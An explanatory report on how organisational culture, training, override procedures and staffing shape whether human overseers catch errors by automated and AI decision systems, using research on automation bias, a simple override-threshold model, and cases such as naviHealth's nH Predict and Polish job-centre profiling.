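# Organisational factors in human oversight of automation: culture, training, override procedures and staffing levels

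## What does human oversight of automation consist of, and which parts does an organisation control?

Human oversight of automation means assigning a person to monitor an automated system and step in to prevent or reduce harm. Pilots do this with an autopilot, control-room staff with a chemical plant, safety drivers with a self-driving car, radiologists with software that reads scans, and caseworkers with programs that sort benefit claims. People who hand long tasks to AI systems now do it too. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk.

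The overseer is whoever has the task of oversight, whatever their job title. An intervention is any action by which the overseer changes what the system does, from correcting one output to stopping the system entirely. An override is an intervention that replaces the system's output with the overseer's own decision. For example, a caseworker overrides a program by moving a claimant out of the category it assigned. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, as distinct from the one that built it.

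*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that twenty researchers wrote after a seminar in 2025, defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Its measure of success is whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to name the overseer, train them and give them a place in its structure. Working near the system is not enough.

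### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

The usual terms for human oversight, "in the loop" and "on the loop", are vague about what the person does. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies oversight by how the person affects the system's outputs. In some arrangements, a person must approve each output before it is issued, as when a clerk signs off every loan. In others, outputs are issued by default, but a person monitoring the system can stop or change them, as when a supervisor watches warehouse robots on a dashboard. Someone who reads last week's logs can affect only later decisions, by adjusting settings or having the system retrained. Oversight counts as live monitoring if the person can act before the output takes effect, so it includes checking a batch of decisions that has waited overnight.

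Gates and switches also fail differently. If the clerk stops working, loans pile up and somebody complains, but if the clerk keeps signing without reading, everything appears to run well. With a switch, even an overseer's absence can go unnoticed, because an inattentive overseer looks the same from outside as an attentive one with nothing to correct.

Baum and Laux conclude that the clerk who signs out of habit is not an overseer, because the role demands preparation and a real capacity to intervene. A clerk who reads each file carefully does protect borrowers, but they argue that this clerk holds two roles, one inside the process and one checking it, and that the first can weaken the critical distance the second needs. Users of AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own, are often in the same position. The agents ask their users for approval as they go, which, as *AI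 Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, blurs the line between user and overseer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends mixing oversight arrangements according to the stakes, and reserving approval of single decisions for cases that involve high values or vulnerable people.

### How a reliable machine changes the person watching it

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. For example, a driver might follow the satnav across a city she knows well and no longer think about the route. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has been working well, as when a cook stops looking through the oven door because the oven has never burnt anything.

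These tendencies lead to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem that the machine did not flag, as when a writer overlooks "form" for "from" because the spelling checker did not underline it. A commission error is following a wrong output, as when a driver follows satnav directions past a no-entry sign.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong instructions. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights in a laboratory, where they tracked a target, watched gauges and reported waypoints. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments never were. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average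 of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Yet the group with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the group without it. A manager who saw only those totals would conclude that the aid had helped, which was true on average but not in the cases for which oversight exists.

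The participants were students and no one's life was at stake, so the exact figures should not be applied to a cockpit or a benefits office, but the general pattern is more reliable. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for the person's attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it. It is therefore partly under the employer's control, since the employer decides how many other tasks the overseer has.

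### Bainbridge's argument

The tasks left to human operators add to the problem of attention. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, observes that designers may regard operators as unreliable and so automate whatever they can. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designer could not work out how to automate, and these tend to be the hard ones.

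In practice, overseers watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practice that automation has removed. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may make the process oscillate around its target, as a beginner would. Knowledge fades too, because recall depends on frequent use, and people retain little from classroom teaching without exercises. Gaube and colleagues report a similar erosion of expertise in work with AI. Overseers also lack a current understanding of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. An overseer responding to an alarm doesn't have that time, and needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual because something is already wrong. According to Johnsen and Park's *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI,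 and remote oversight* (2025), people can need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis.

Monitoring is also difficult for people. Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making the overseer keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Human-factors researchers now speak of an "automation conundrum". *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) describes it in much the same terms as Bainbridge, saying that as automation becomes more reliable, the person overseeing it becomes less alert and less able to step in.

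Bainbridge called checking a computer's decisions an impossible task for the operator. The organisation installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the decisions can be fully specified, the computer makes them faster, and weighs more factors, than anyone can follow. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

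That conclusion is strongest for fast control by fixed rules and weaker where the overseer has information the machine lacks, as when a caseworker has just spoken to the claimant. Still, it limits what an employer can achieve with more staff or better training. For failures that unfold within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge held that only a reliable automatic response will do, and that if none is possible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. In other cases, the most successful systems may need the largest investment in training, even though they rarely need a person to intervene.

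### Four conditions for effective oversight

Bainbridge explained why overseeing automation is hard. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that a person would need in order to do it.

The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button on a factory robot provides it, but the overseer lacks it if the button is broken or the workplace ignores their actions by default. Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would help. Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can destroy it, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving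 due weight to the interests of everyone affected.

All four conditions have to hold, so excellent information cannot make up for a button that does not work. Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If they are right, an overseer whom the employer has left without information, authority or rest is not fairly to blame when the system does harm, even if the job description assigns them that responsibility. Gaube and colleagues warn that responsibility instead moves from designers and organisations onto the overseer, who becomes the scapegoat.

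The four conditions come from conceptual analysis and do not specify how much of each is enough. They are also hard to apply to one common situation, in which an overseer sees the error, can override the system and knows what to do, but holds back for fear of the boss's reaction. Sterz and colleagues treat a similar case as a problem of intentions: people who must file a report after every override, and who expect to have no good explanation, may let a wrong output stand. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, adapts the list in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It replaces self-control with "agency" and counts fear of consequences as a lack of agency. The EDPS's reading seems more useful because it raises the question of who created the fear.

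### What the employer decides

Gaube and colleagues divide the factors that make oversight work into human (knowledge, skill, motivation), technical (reliability, interfaces, warnings) and organisational (time, resources, the work environment, clear responsibilities). An employer also influences the human factors, because it chooses the training and rewards that affect skill and motivation. An organisation that buys its software has the least control over the technical factors, though it still chooses the product. It directly controls its culture, training, procedures and staffing.

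The table relates those four factors to the conditions. It extends the reasoning of Sterz and colleagues, who use narrower categories such as job design, role conflict, accountability and time pressure. They argue for the direction of each factor's effect but do not estimate its size.

| Factor | Conditions it can support | How it can undermine them |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | Fitting intentions, causal power | Targets that reward quick acceptance pull the overseer's aims away from catching errors; a manager who forbids overrides removes the power to act |
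| Training | All four | A course that shows only correct outputs leaves people unable to recognise wrong ones |
| Procedures | Causal power, epistemic access | Unclear rules leave people unsure whether they may act; a burdensome report makes them reluctant to |
| Staffing | Epistemic access, self-control | Too many cases leave no time to look and wear people out; in the extreme, the chance to act lapses first |

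Workplaces often fail on several of these factors at once. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Culture can also influence decisions without any prohibition. The EDPS cites experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, in which employees tended to put the company's interests before fairness whether those interests were explicit or only implied.

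The employer also decides how many levels of oversight to have. Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three. In a hospital, a radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting an AI-generated report on one patient. A developer provides systemic oversight by watching for declining performance across many scans and retraining the system. An officer provides compliance oversight by using patient reports to demand that retraining. People at the upper levels can notice faults that show only across many cases, and Baum and Laux add that they can provide independence where the front-line person has to both run and check the process. But adding overseers can also make responsibility unclear. When Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring process, they found that responsibility could end up with neither of the two people formally assigned to oversee it. A deployer has to test whether any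 level catches errors, since the presence of overseers does not prove it.

### An invented case

Ruth, a hospital pharmacist with twelve years' experience, oversees software that checks and adjusts prescribed doses. One evening a clerk enters a four-year-old's weight, 35 pounds, in a field meant for kilograms, and the software more than doubles the dose. Ruth pauses because the dose looks high.

She has about forty seconds to decide, and opening the child's chart takes three minutes. She is nine hours into her shift, sixty orders are waiting, and the hospital has left the second evening post vacant since spring. Her training was one morning with the vendor, who showed her the screens and only correct adjustments. She does not know that the software takes the child's weight from the admissions desk, and she assumes it is using a lab result she has not seen. She can accept the dose with one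 click, but to override it she must write a justification and reach the duty doctor, who is in surgery. At a team meeting last month, her manager named a colleague who had overridden five doses, four of which the software had got right.

Ruth accepted the dose even though her override button worked all evening and she wanted the child to be safe. A second pharmacist would have given her time to open the chart, which showed the correct weight. Better training alone might have been enough, because someone who knows that the weight field is unreliable can check it in seconds. A shorter form and a different manager would have let her act on a suspicion she could not yet prove.

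## What does a person risk by overriding the machine?

Ruth suspected that the dose was wrong but could not prove it. Whether an overseer in her position steps in depends partly on how sure she has to be, which depends on what will happen to her if she is wrong. A small model makes this relationship precise. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and overseers don't make these calculations at work, but it gives a way to compare workplaces.

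### The override threshold

Suppose that overriding the machine always takes the overseer some effort, k, such as filling in a form, making a phone call or waiting for the duty doctor. If she overrides the machine and it was right, she also takes some blame, a. If she accepts its output and it was wrong, she takes blame m. Let p be the probability that the machine is wrong, and let k, a and m be measured in the same units.

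Accepting the output costs her pm on average. Overriding costs k for certain, plus a whenever the machine was right, which comes to k + (1 − p)a on average. Overriding is the cheaper choice when

pm > k + (1 − p)a

Adding pa to both sides gives p(m + a) > k + a, and dividing by m + a gives

p > (k + a) / (m + a)

The fraction on the right is the override threshold: how probable a machine error must seem before overriding is worth it to the overseer.

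Suppose that at one hospital a single click is enough to override (k = 0), a needless override earns a mild remark (a = 1) and a missed error leads to a serious inquiry (m = 9). The threshold there is 10%. Ruth's hospital is closer to k = 1, a = 6 and m = 2, which gives a threshold of 87.5%. A pharmacist at Ruth's hospital who thinks a dose is 70% likely to be wrong will still accept it, because on average she loses 1.4 by accepting and 2.8 by overriding. At the one-click hospital, she would override with the same doubts.

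If m is smaller than k, the threshold is above 100%, so overriding is never in the pharmacist's own interest. Even if she is certain of the error, overriding brings her a greater loss (k) than the one it avoids (m).

The employer sets all three numbers. It designs the form, its managers react to needless overrides, and it decides whether anyone traces a bad outcome back to the person who let it through. An override usually leaves a record, while a wrong output that nobody questions may leave none. If only one wrong dose in ten comes to light at the one-click hospital, the expected blame for accepting a wrong dose falls from 9 to 0.9, and the threshold for overriding rises from 10% to about 53% without any rule change or threat.

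Some remedies also do less than one might expect. At Ruth's hospital, abolishing the form would lower the threshold only from 87.5% to 75%. Keeping the form but ending the blame for needless overrides would lower it to 50%, and also raising m to 9 would lower it to 11%. These measures would rank differently with different starting numbers, so an employer would need to know whether the form or the blame discourages overrides more before spending money on a better form.

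A person with a low threshold for overriding the software will often be wrong. If they override doses that each have a 20% chance of error, the software will have been right about four times out of five. The colleague whom Ruth's manager named at the team meeting had that record. That record might have been good, depending on how the harm a wrong dose does to a child compares with the delay from a needless check. In jobs where needless overrides also do serious harm, an employer has reason to want a higher threshold.

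The model leaves out conscience. An overseer who cares about the patient feels bad about a wrong output even if nobody finds out, which has the same effect as a larger m. The model also treats p as given, but p is the overseer's own estimate, and automation bias can lower it before the overseer considers blame.

### Length-of-stay targets at naviHealth

A well-documented case of pressure on overseers comes from American health insurance. naviHealth manages rehabilitation care for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of US public insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, predicts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing them with a database of six million earlier patients. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents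 and interviewed former employees about how the company used the prediction.

A case manager at naviHealth collects the patient's records, runs the algorithm, and then either argues for more care or recommends that payment stop. A physician at the company makes the final decision, so the case manager can only recommend an override. But a physician with many files seems unlikely to extend a stay unless someone has asked for it.

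According to the documents, naviHealth set case managers a target in 2022 of keeping their patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. It narrowed the target to less than 1% for 2023. The company calculated the difference across all of a case manager's patients, so ten patients with 100 projected days between them could stay no more than 101 days in total.

The target therefore gave each case manager a limited number of extra days to share among patients who stayed longer than the algorithm projected. One case manager told Ross and Herman of having 27 patients, one of whom had a projected stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same projection, the total would be 459 days. A 3% allowance would add nearly 14 days, and a 1% allowance fewer than five. LeadingAge, a group that represents nursing homes, described a patient with a projected stay of 13.2 days whose prescription for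 intravenous medicine ran 16 days longer. Keeping that patient until the medicine ended would have used more than three times the 1% allowance, unless other patients left early. The 2023 document counted short stays towards the target, including those of patients who soon went back to hospital, so these stays could offset another patient's extra days.

In the model, people were blamed for overriding only if the machine had been right. But former employees said that missing the length-of-stay target exposed them to discipline, and possibly dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. A penalty that applies to justified and unjustified overrides alike belongs in k, and a large enough k pushes the threshold past 100%. A case manager could then be certain that a patient was too ill to go home and still be better off saying nothing.

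Appeals provided some check on wrong denials. Patients could appeal to an outside contractor, and naviHealth tracked how many appeals each case manager's patients made. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and former case manager, recalled a supervisor telling her that her number of appeals was too high and asking whether she had found out why patients were appealing. She had the impression that managers thought she should have explained more to them. If so, a case manager could get into trouble for the appeal rather than for the wrong denial, and could avoid it by persuading the patient to accept the decision. Another former case manager said that when a patient won an appeal, a supervisor had her request new records immediately to restart the review, and that another denial almost always followed. The company replied that repeated denials can be justified, for example when a ramp the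 patient needed at home has since been installed, and that it asked about appeals to improve its service.

Lynch said the company fired her in the spring of 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she attributed to her caseload. Her dismissal is consistent with punishment for overriding, but it doesn't show whether the company would have fired a case manager who missed only the length-of-stay target.

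The company disputes much of this account. It says that nH Predict is a guide for families and care providers, that physicians make adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria, and that claims of incentives to use the tool to deny care are false. It does not deny having the 1% target. A spokesperson described the target as one of several performance measures, and said that supervisors would look more closely at why a case manager missed it and would not judge the employee on that number alone.

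| Claim | Where it comes from | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Case managers had to keep stays within 3%, later 1%, of the prediction | Internal documents | Describes the 1% target as one measure among several |
| Missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal | Former employees | Says it judges staff on many factors |
| Physicians deferred to the algorithm over case managers' advice | Former employees and internal messages | Says it trains physicians to read the whole file and apply Medicare's rules |
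| The algorithm decided coverage in place of physicians | The lawsuit | Denies it |
| More than 90% of the algorithm's denials were wrong | The lawsuit, from denials that patients appealed | Denies any liability |

### Was it the threat of punishment?

The documents show that the target existed, but not how many patients lost care because a case manager was afraid of missing it. Ross and Herman spoke to three former employees for their article on the targets and five for an earlier one. Former employees who agree to talk to reporters may be more aggrieved than people who stayed. Still, several of those interviewed objected to how managers applied the algorithm but found it useful for understanding a patient's condition, and one supported it because it got people home sooner and infections are less likely there.

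Some of the same former employees also cited lack of time and futility as reasons for not overriding. The case manager with 27 patients had 40 during one recent week, and said it was impossible to process every case correctly. Lynch and the other case managers said physicians refused most of their requests for longer stays. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained in internal messages that physicians were ending payment for patients whom staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

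Staff at naviHealth also relied on the prediction before UnitedHealth owned the company. In 2019 the algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. A naviHealth medical director cited that figure in asserting that she no longer qualified for care, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes recorded that she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later a judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". As far as the documents show, case managers did not yet have a 3% target, so it cannot explain her case. Former employees nevertheless say the work changed after UnitedHealth took over. One medical reviewer said that following the algorithm instead of clinical judgment was "very different" from how the company had worked before.

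The target did not produce full compliance either. In a 2023 internal presentation that tracked a group of case managers month by month, the group met the 1% target early in the year but drifted above it in the summer.

Until November 2023, naviHealth required staff handling advance requests for rehabilitation to send requests for whole categories of patients, such as most permanent nursing home residents, to a physician. According to current and former employees, the physician usually refused them. Then managers told staff that they no longer had to work within "very strict parameters". The company said an internal review had found that more cases could be handled without a physician. Comparing refusals before and after the change would have given a better idea of how much the restrictions mattered, but naviHealth told Ross and Herman that it did not know its denial rates.

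### Where the lawsuit stands

In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. Healthcare Dive, citing the complaint, reported that UnitedHealth stopped covering his nursing-home stay after two and a half weeks, against his doctors' advice, and that his family paid up to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

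The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the complaint. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the plaintiffs took the figure from the share of appealed denials that were reversed. That share doesn't establish the error rate among all denials. The rate could be much lower, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but it could also be high, because many patients are too ill or too poorly informed to appeal.

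The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Potter reports a higher rate across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, when about 12% of refused requests for advance approval were appealed and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. By either figure, most refusals never reach anyone who could judge them to be mistakes. In the model, this keeps m low for the people who made the refusals.

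Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims because federal law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), UnitedHealth's coverage documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the remaining question is whether the company kept to that when it used the algorithm. Punishing staff for overriding the algorithm matters as evidence, though it is not itself the legal wrong at issue, because a physician's signature would mean less if everyone below the physician had reason to follow the prediction.

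In that March 2026 order, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, leaving that for later in the case. But she required UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about rehabilitation. She refused the plaintiffs' request for the disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee and for the algorithm's source code.

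UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in July 2019. It bought naviHealth in 2020, and the targets that STAT reported date from 2022 and 2023. Records covering all of these changes could show whether and when discipline became harsher. The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the algorithm in 2019. Ross and Herman's documents date the 3% target to three years later, which makes it hard to attribute the rise in denials to the targets.

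A trial is at least a year away. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients as a class, and set the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) followed a hearing on 1 September at which Elkins extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence by a month and told both sides to propose other new dates, so the later stages may slip too. UnitedHealth Group denied any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026), filed three days after the hearing.

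Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a class action on nearly identical facts. A suit against Cigna instead alleges that a system called PxDx let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second, according to Potter. Cigna denies wrongdoing. If the allegation is true, a doctor could reject hundreds of claims in the time it takes to read one file properly, so the effort saved could explain the denials even without any threat from managers.

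### Polish job centres

At naviHealth, one company set everyone's targets. In Poland, job centres in almost 350 towns and cities used the same program under the same law, so the effect of local management is easier to see.

The program sorted people using 24 pieces of information. Staff recorded eight of these at registration, including age, gender and disability, and gathered the rest in a computer-based interview. The category determined what help a person could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article about the government's decision to scrap the system, reports that about 30% of people were in the category for those with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. In practice, job centres had little to offer them. Someone placed in the wrong category could therefore miss out on a training course or a grant to start a business.

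According to early statistics, clerks overrode the computer's result in just under 1 in 100 cases. The share of a system's outputs that overseers change is called the override rate. A low rate is not necessarily bad. If the program had been right 99 times in 100, this rate would have been about right.

In an official evaluation, 44% of the job centres called the program useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination, because women, single mothers, disabled people and rural residents could fare worse under its scoring rules. These findings don't show what share of people were put in the wrong category, but they make it hard to believe that clerks accepted 99% of the results because they agreed with them.

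AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. A clerk who fears a reprimand needs stronger grounds to override the machine, but might still do so when it is obviously wrong. If her manager banned overrides altogether, encouraging her to be braver would be pointless because she would have no decision to make.

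Clerks risked little by accepting a wrong result. The law that introduced the system gave unemployed people no right to learn how it had scored them, challenge its decision or demand a human review. Many complained anyway under general administrative law, but a clerk who left someone in the wrong category could usually expect to hear nothing more about it. If she overrode the system, the decision was her own, and a supervisor could ask her to defend it.

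The ministry contributed to the problem by presenting the program as advice, with the final decision left to staff, while also wanting job centres to make more standardised decisions. Whenever clerks used their discretion to override the program, they also departed from the standard. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to correct it. They discuss this ambiguous policy along with electronic surveillance, the role of local managers and working conditions, and conclude that the reluctance depended on context.

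They also found that some clerks worked around the program without openly correcting it. Clerks could do this when recording interview answers. For example, when a person named their main obstacle to returning to work, the clerk had to match the answer to one of 22 options, and a different choice could change the score. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, describes clerks who adjusted the category to what the unemployed person expected.

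A workaround takes the clerk little effort, and no supervisor will ask about an override that does not appear in the records, so k is small and a is close to zero. For everyone else, it is a poor substitute for a recorded override. The statistics count the case as one in which clerk and computer agreed, so the ministry cannot learn from it where the scoring rules go wrong. The figure of just under 1 in 100 also understates, by an unknown amount, how often staff changed the outcome. The next person with the same problem may meet a clerk who enters the answers as given. And a clerk who adjusts answers to suit a sympathetic applicant is no longer checking the program against anything.

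In many offices the computer effectively made the decision, while in others staff treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. AlgorithmWatch links the difference to local organisational culture. Since the program was the same everywhere, its design cannot be the whole explanation. Punishment may be part of it, but managers were not assigned to offices at random, so offices with stricter managers could also have had more claimants per clerk, or less money for the help that a better category would have made available. The interviews add the clerks' own reasons, which a comparison of offices lacks. These reasons also need some caution, since it is more comfortable for clerks to say that a supervisor would object than to admit that they didn't check.

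### Following the machine without a threat

The EDPS says fear of the consequences is one reason overseers may hold back from overriding a system, but they follow wrong outputs even when nobody threatens them. The students in Skitka's flight simulator had no job to lose, yet they followed most of the false instructions. The EDPS also describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones.

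An overseer who follows the machine for fear of blame looks, from outside, the same as one who trusts it. From 2017, police in Durham, in the north of England, used a program that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS treats this as a classic case of automation bias. It may well be, but officers may also fear an inquiry if they release a suspect rated "high" who then commits a violent crime. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a promise not to punish overrides would help a worried officer but not one who never doubted the rating.

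Employers can also influence decisions without any threat. In the European Commission's experiments on hiring and lending, implying the company's interests was enough. This is relevant to naviHealth, where case managers knew that shorter stays saved money whether or not they had a target to meet. However, the experiments are not evidence about punishment. A loan officer may follow the company's interests because she expects a reprimand if she doesn't, or because she thinks that serving the company is her job. To separate these motives, a researcher would have to vary the blame while keeping the software, the caseload and the company's goals the same, as laboratory experiments on accountability try to do.

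## Do accountability, reward and protection from blame improve intervention?

An employer that wants overseers to catch more errors can make them answer for their decisions, pay them to check, or promise not to punish honest mistakes. Researchers have tested accountability and payment in experiments with automated systems. The practice of protecting people from blame comes from aviation, medicine and manufacturing, and the argument for using it in the oversight of automation relies mainly on analogy with those fields.

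### Answering for one's decisions

In psychology, accountability is the expectation of having to explain a decision to someone. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) distinguishes it from responsibility, which is an obligation. A night guard is responsible for a warehouse whether or not anyone checks on him, and he is also accountable if he expects the manager to ask in the morning why a door was open.

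Early experiments suggested that accountability reduces automation bias. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues found less of this bias among people who saw themselves as accountable for accuracy or performance. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, accountable participants made fewer omission and commission errors, according to Wilkins. The effect probably depends on what people are accountable for, because attention is limited. In Skitka's flight simulator, a student who expected questions about how closely she had tracked the moving target would have had a reason to watch the target and neglect the gauges.

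Accountability may also compensate for an unreliable decision aid. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates had to tell friend from enemy in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. If the students were split evenly, each of the four groups had only 13 members, and a real difference can easily go undetected in groups that small.

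In a study of professional pilots on simulated flights with computerised instruments, by contrast, imposing accountability made no significant difference to performance. When the researchers went back over the data, they found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that an airline could improve checking by making its pilots feel more accountable, because conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more whatever their employer does.

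Telling people that they were responsible for a decision also failed to make them check an AI system's recommendations more thoroughly in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023). Participants used the recommendations to shortlist job applicants. One group received general information about the system, a second learned that it could make errors, and a third learned that they were responsible for the decision. Only the warning about errors led people to check more thoroughly. People who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants.

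### Why the results differ

The students were less accountable than the pilots to begin with. A student in a laboratory normally answers to nobody, so expecting to explain herself is a large change. A pilot already answers to an airline and a regulator, and on a real flight would be on board if anything went wrong, so being questioned by one more person adds little.

The people choosing job applicants were told that they were responsible, but this is weaker than having to explain their choices to an interviewer. The message also didn't tell them what to look for. In terms of the override threshold, a warning about errors makes the overseer think the machine is more likely to be wrong, whereas a reminder of responsibility at most makes it worse for her to miss an error she doesn't suspect.

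The effect of accountability also depends on whether people are accountable for an outcome or for the process that led to it. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) report that process accountability has improved judgment in a wide range of tasks, while outcome accountability has had mostly negative side effects. One likely reason is that people who expect to justify how they reached a judgment pay more attention to the problem.

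Overseers may also make whatever decision they think the person they answer to wants. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that anticipating someone else's preferences can lead to worse decisions. According to a research review that Wilkins cites, accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know who their audience will be. The case managers at naviHealth were in nearly the opposite position, because they answered for an outcome, the length of stay, to managers who had put their wishes in writing.

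An employer can't easily hide what it wants, but it can have someone outside the overseer's line of management ask for explanations of both acceptances and overrides. If a hospital asks its pharmacists to explain only the doses they stopped, they will learn to stop fewer doses.

Accountability can also change behaviour without improving the result. Wilkins had 40 people play a hospital scheduling game alongside a computer player, and told half of them that an expert would interview them afterwards about their strategy. That half gave the computer player an average of 13.9 doctors, nurses and surgeons, against 9.25 in the other half, but the total number of patients treated by person and computer did not differ significantly between the two groups. The comparison is also biased in favour of accountability, because Wilkins told the other half that a broken hard drive meant no data was being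 collected, which gave them less reason to try.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Money is a more direct way to change what checking is worth to the overseer. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use a model in which a correct decision earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working out the answer oneself takes effort worth λ. Let P_AI be the probability that the AI is right and P_H the probability that the person would be right alone. Someone who cares only about these payoffs accepts the AI's answer when

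P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

If γ and β are both 5 and λ is 1, the fraction is 0.1. A person who would be right 80% of the time then accepts the answer of an AI that is right 70% of the time, even if she knows her own answer would be better, because the improvement isn't worth the effort to her. A bonus of λ / P_H, here 1.25, for correct independent answers removes the problem, because she earns it 80% of the time and it therefore offsets her effort on average.

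Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or choose one themselves. A third earned 6p for every correct answer, however they reached it. Another third earned 3p, plus a flat bonus of 3p if they chose to solve the image themselves. The rest earned 3p, plus a targeted bonus of 6p for solving images on which the AI had low confidence.

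With no bonus, people accepted the AI's answer without trying to solve the image themselves for 50.5% of images. The flat bonus cut this to 13.0% and the targeted bonus to 19.9%. But accuracy barely changed, at 64.3% with no bonus, 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Many people in the flat-bonus group chose to solve an image and then entered the answer the AI had already given them. They probably agreed with it in some cases, but participants also wrote that they did this for the money.

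The paper reports both changes in accuracy as statistically significant, using a method that gives more weight to participants whose performance was measured more precisely. With 60 people in each group, differences this small (about a tenth of a standard deviation) would not normally be distinguishable from chance. The most promising result is that accuracy on images where people tend to do better than the AI rose from 49.9% to 57.3% with the targeted bonus. Participants offered that bonus also worked more slowly, finishing 23.6 images on average, compared with 25.4 for those offered no bonus.

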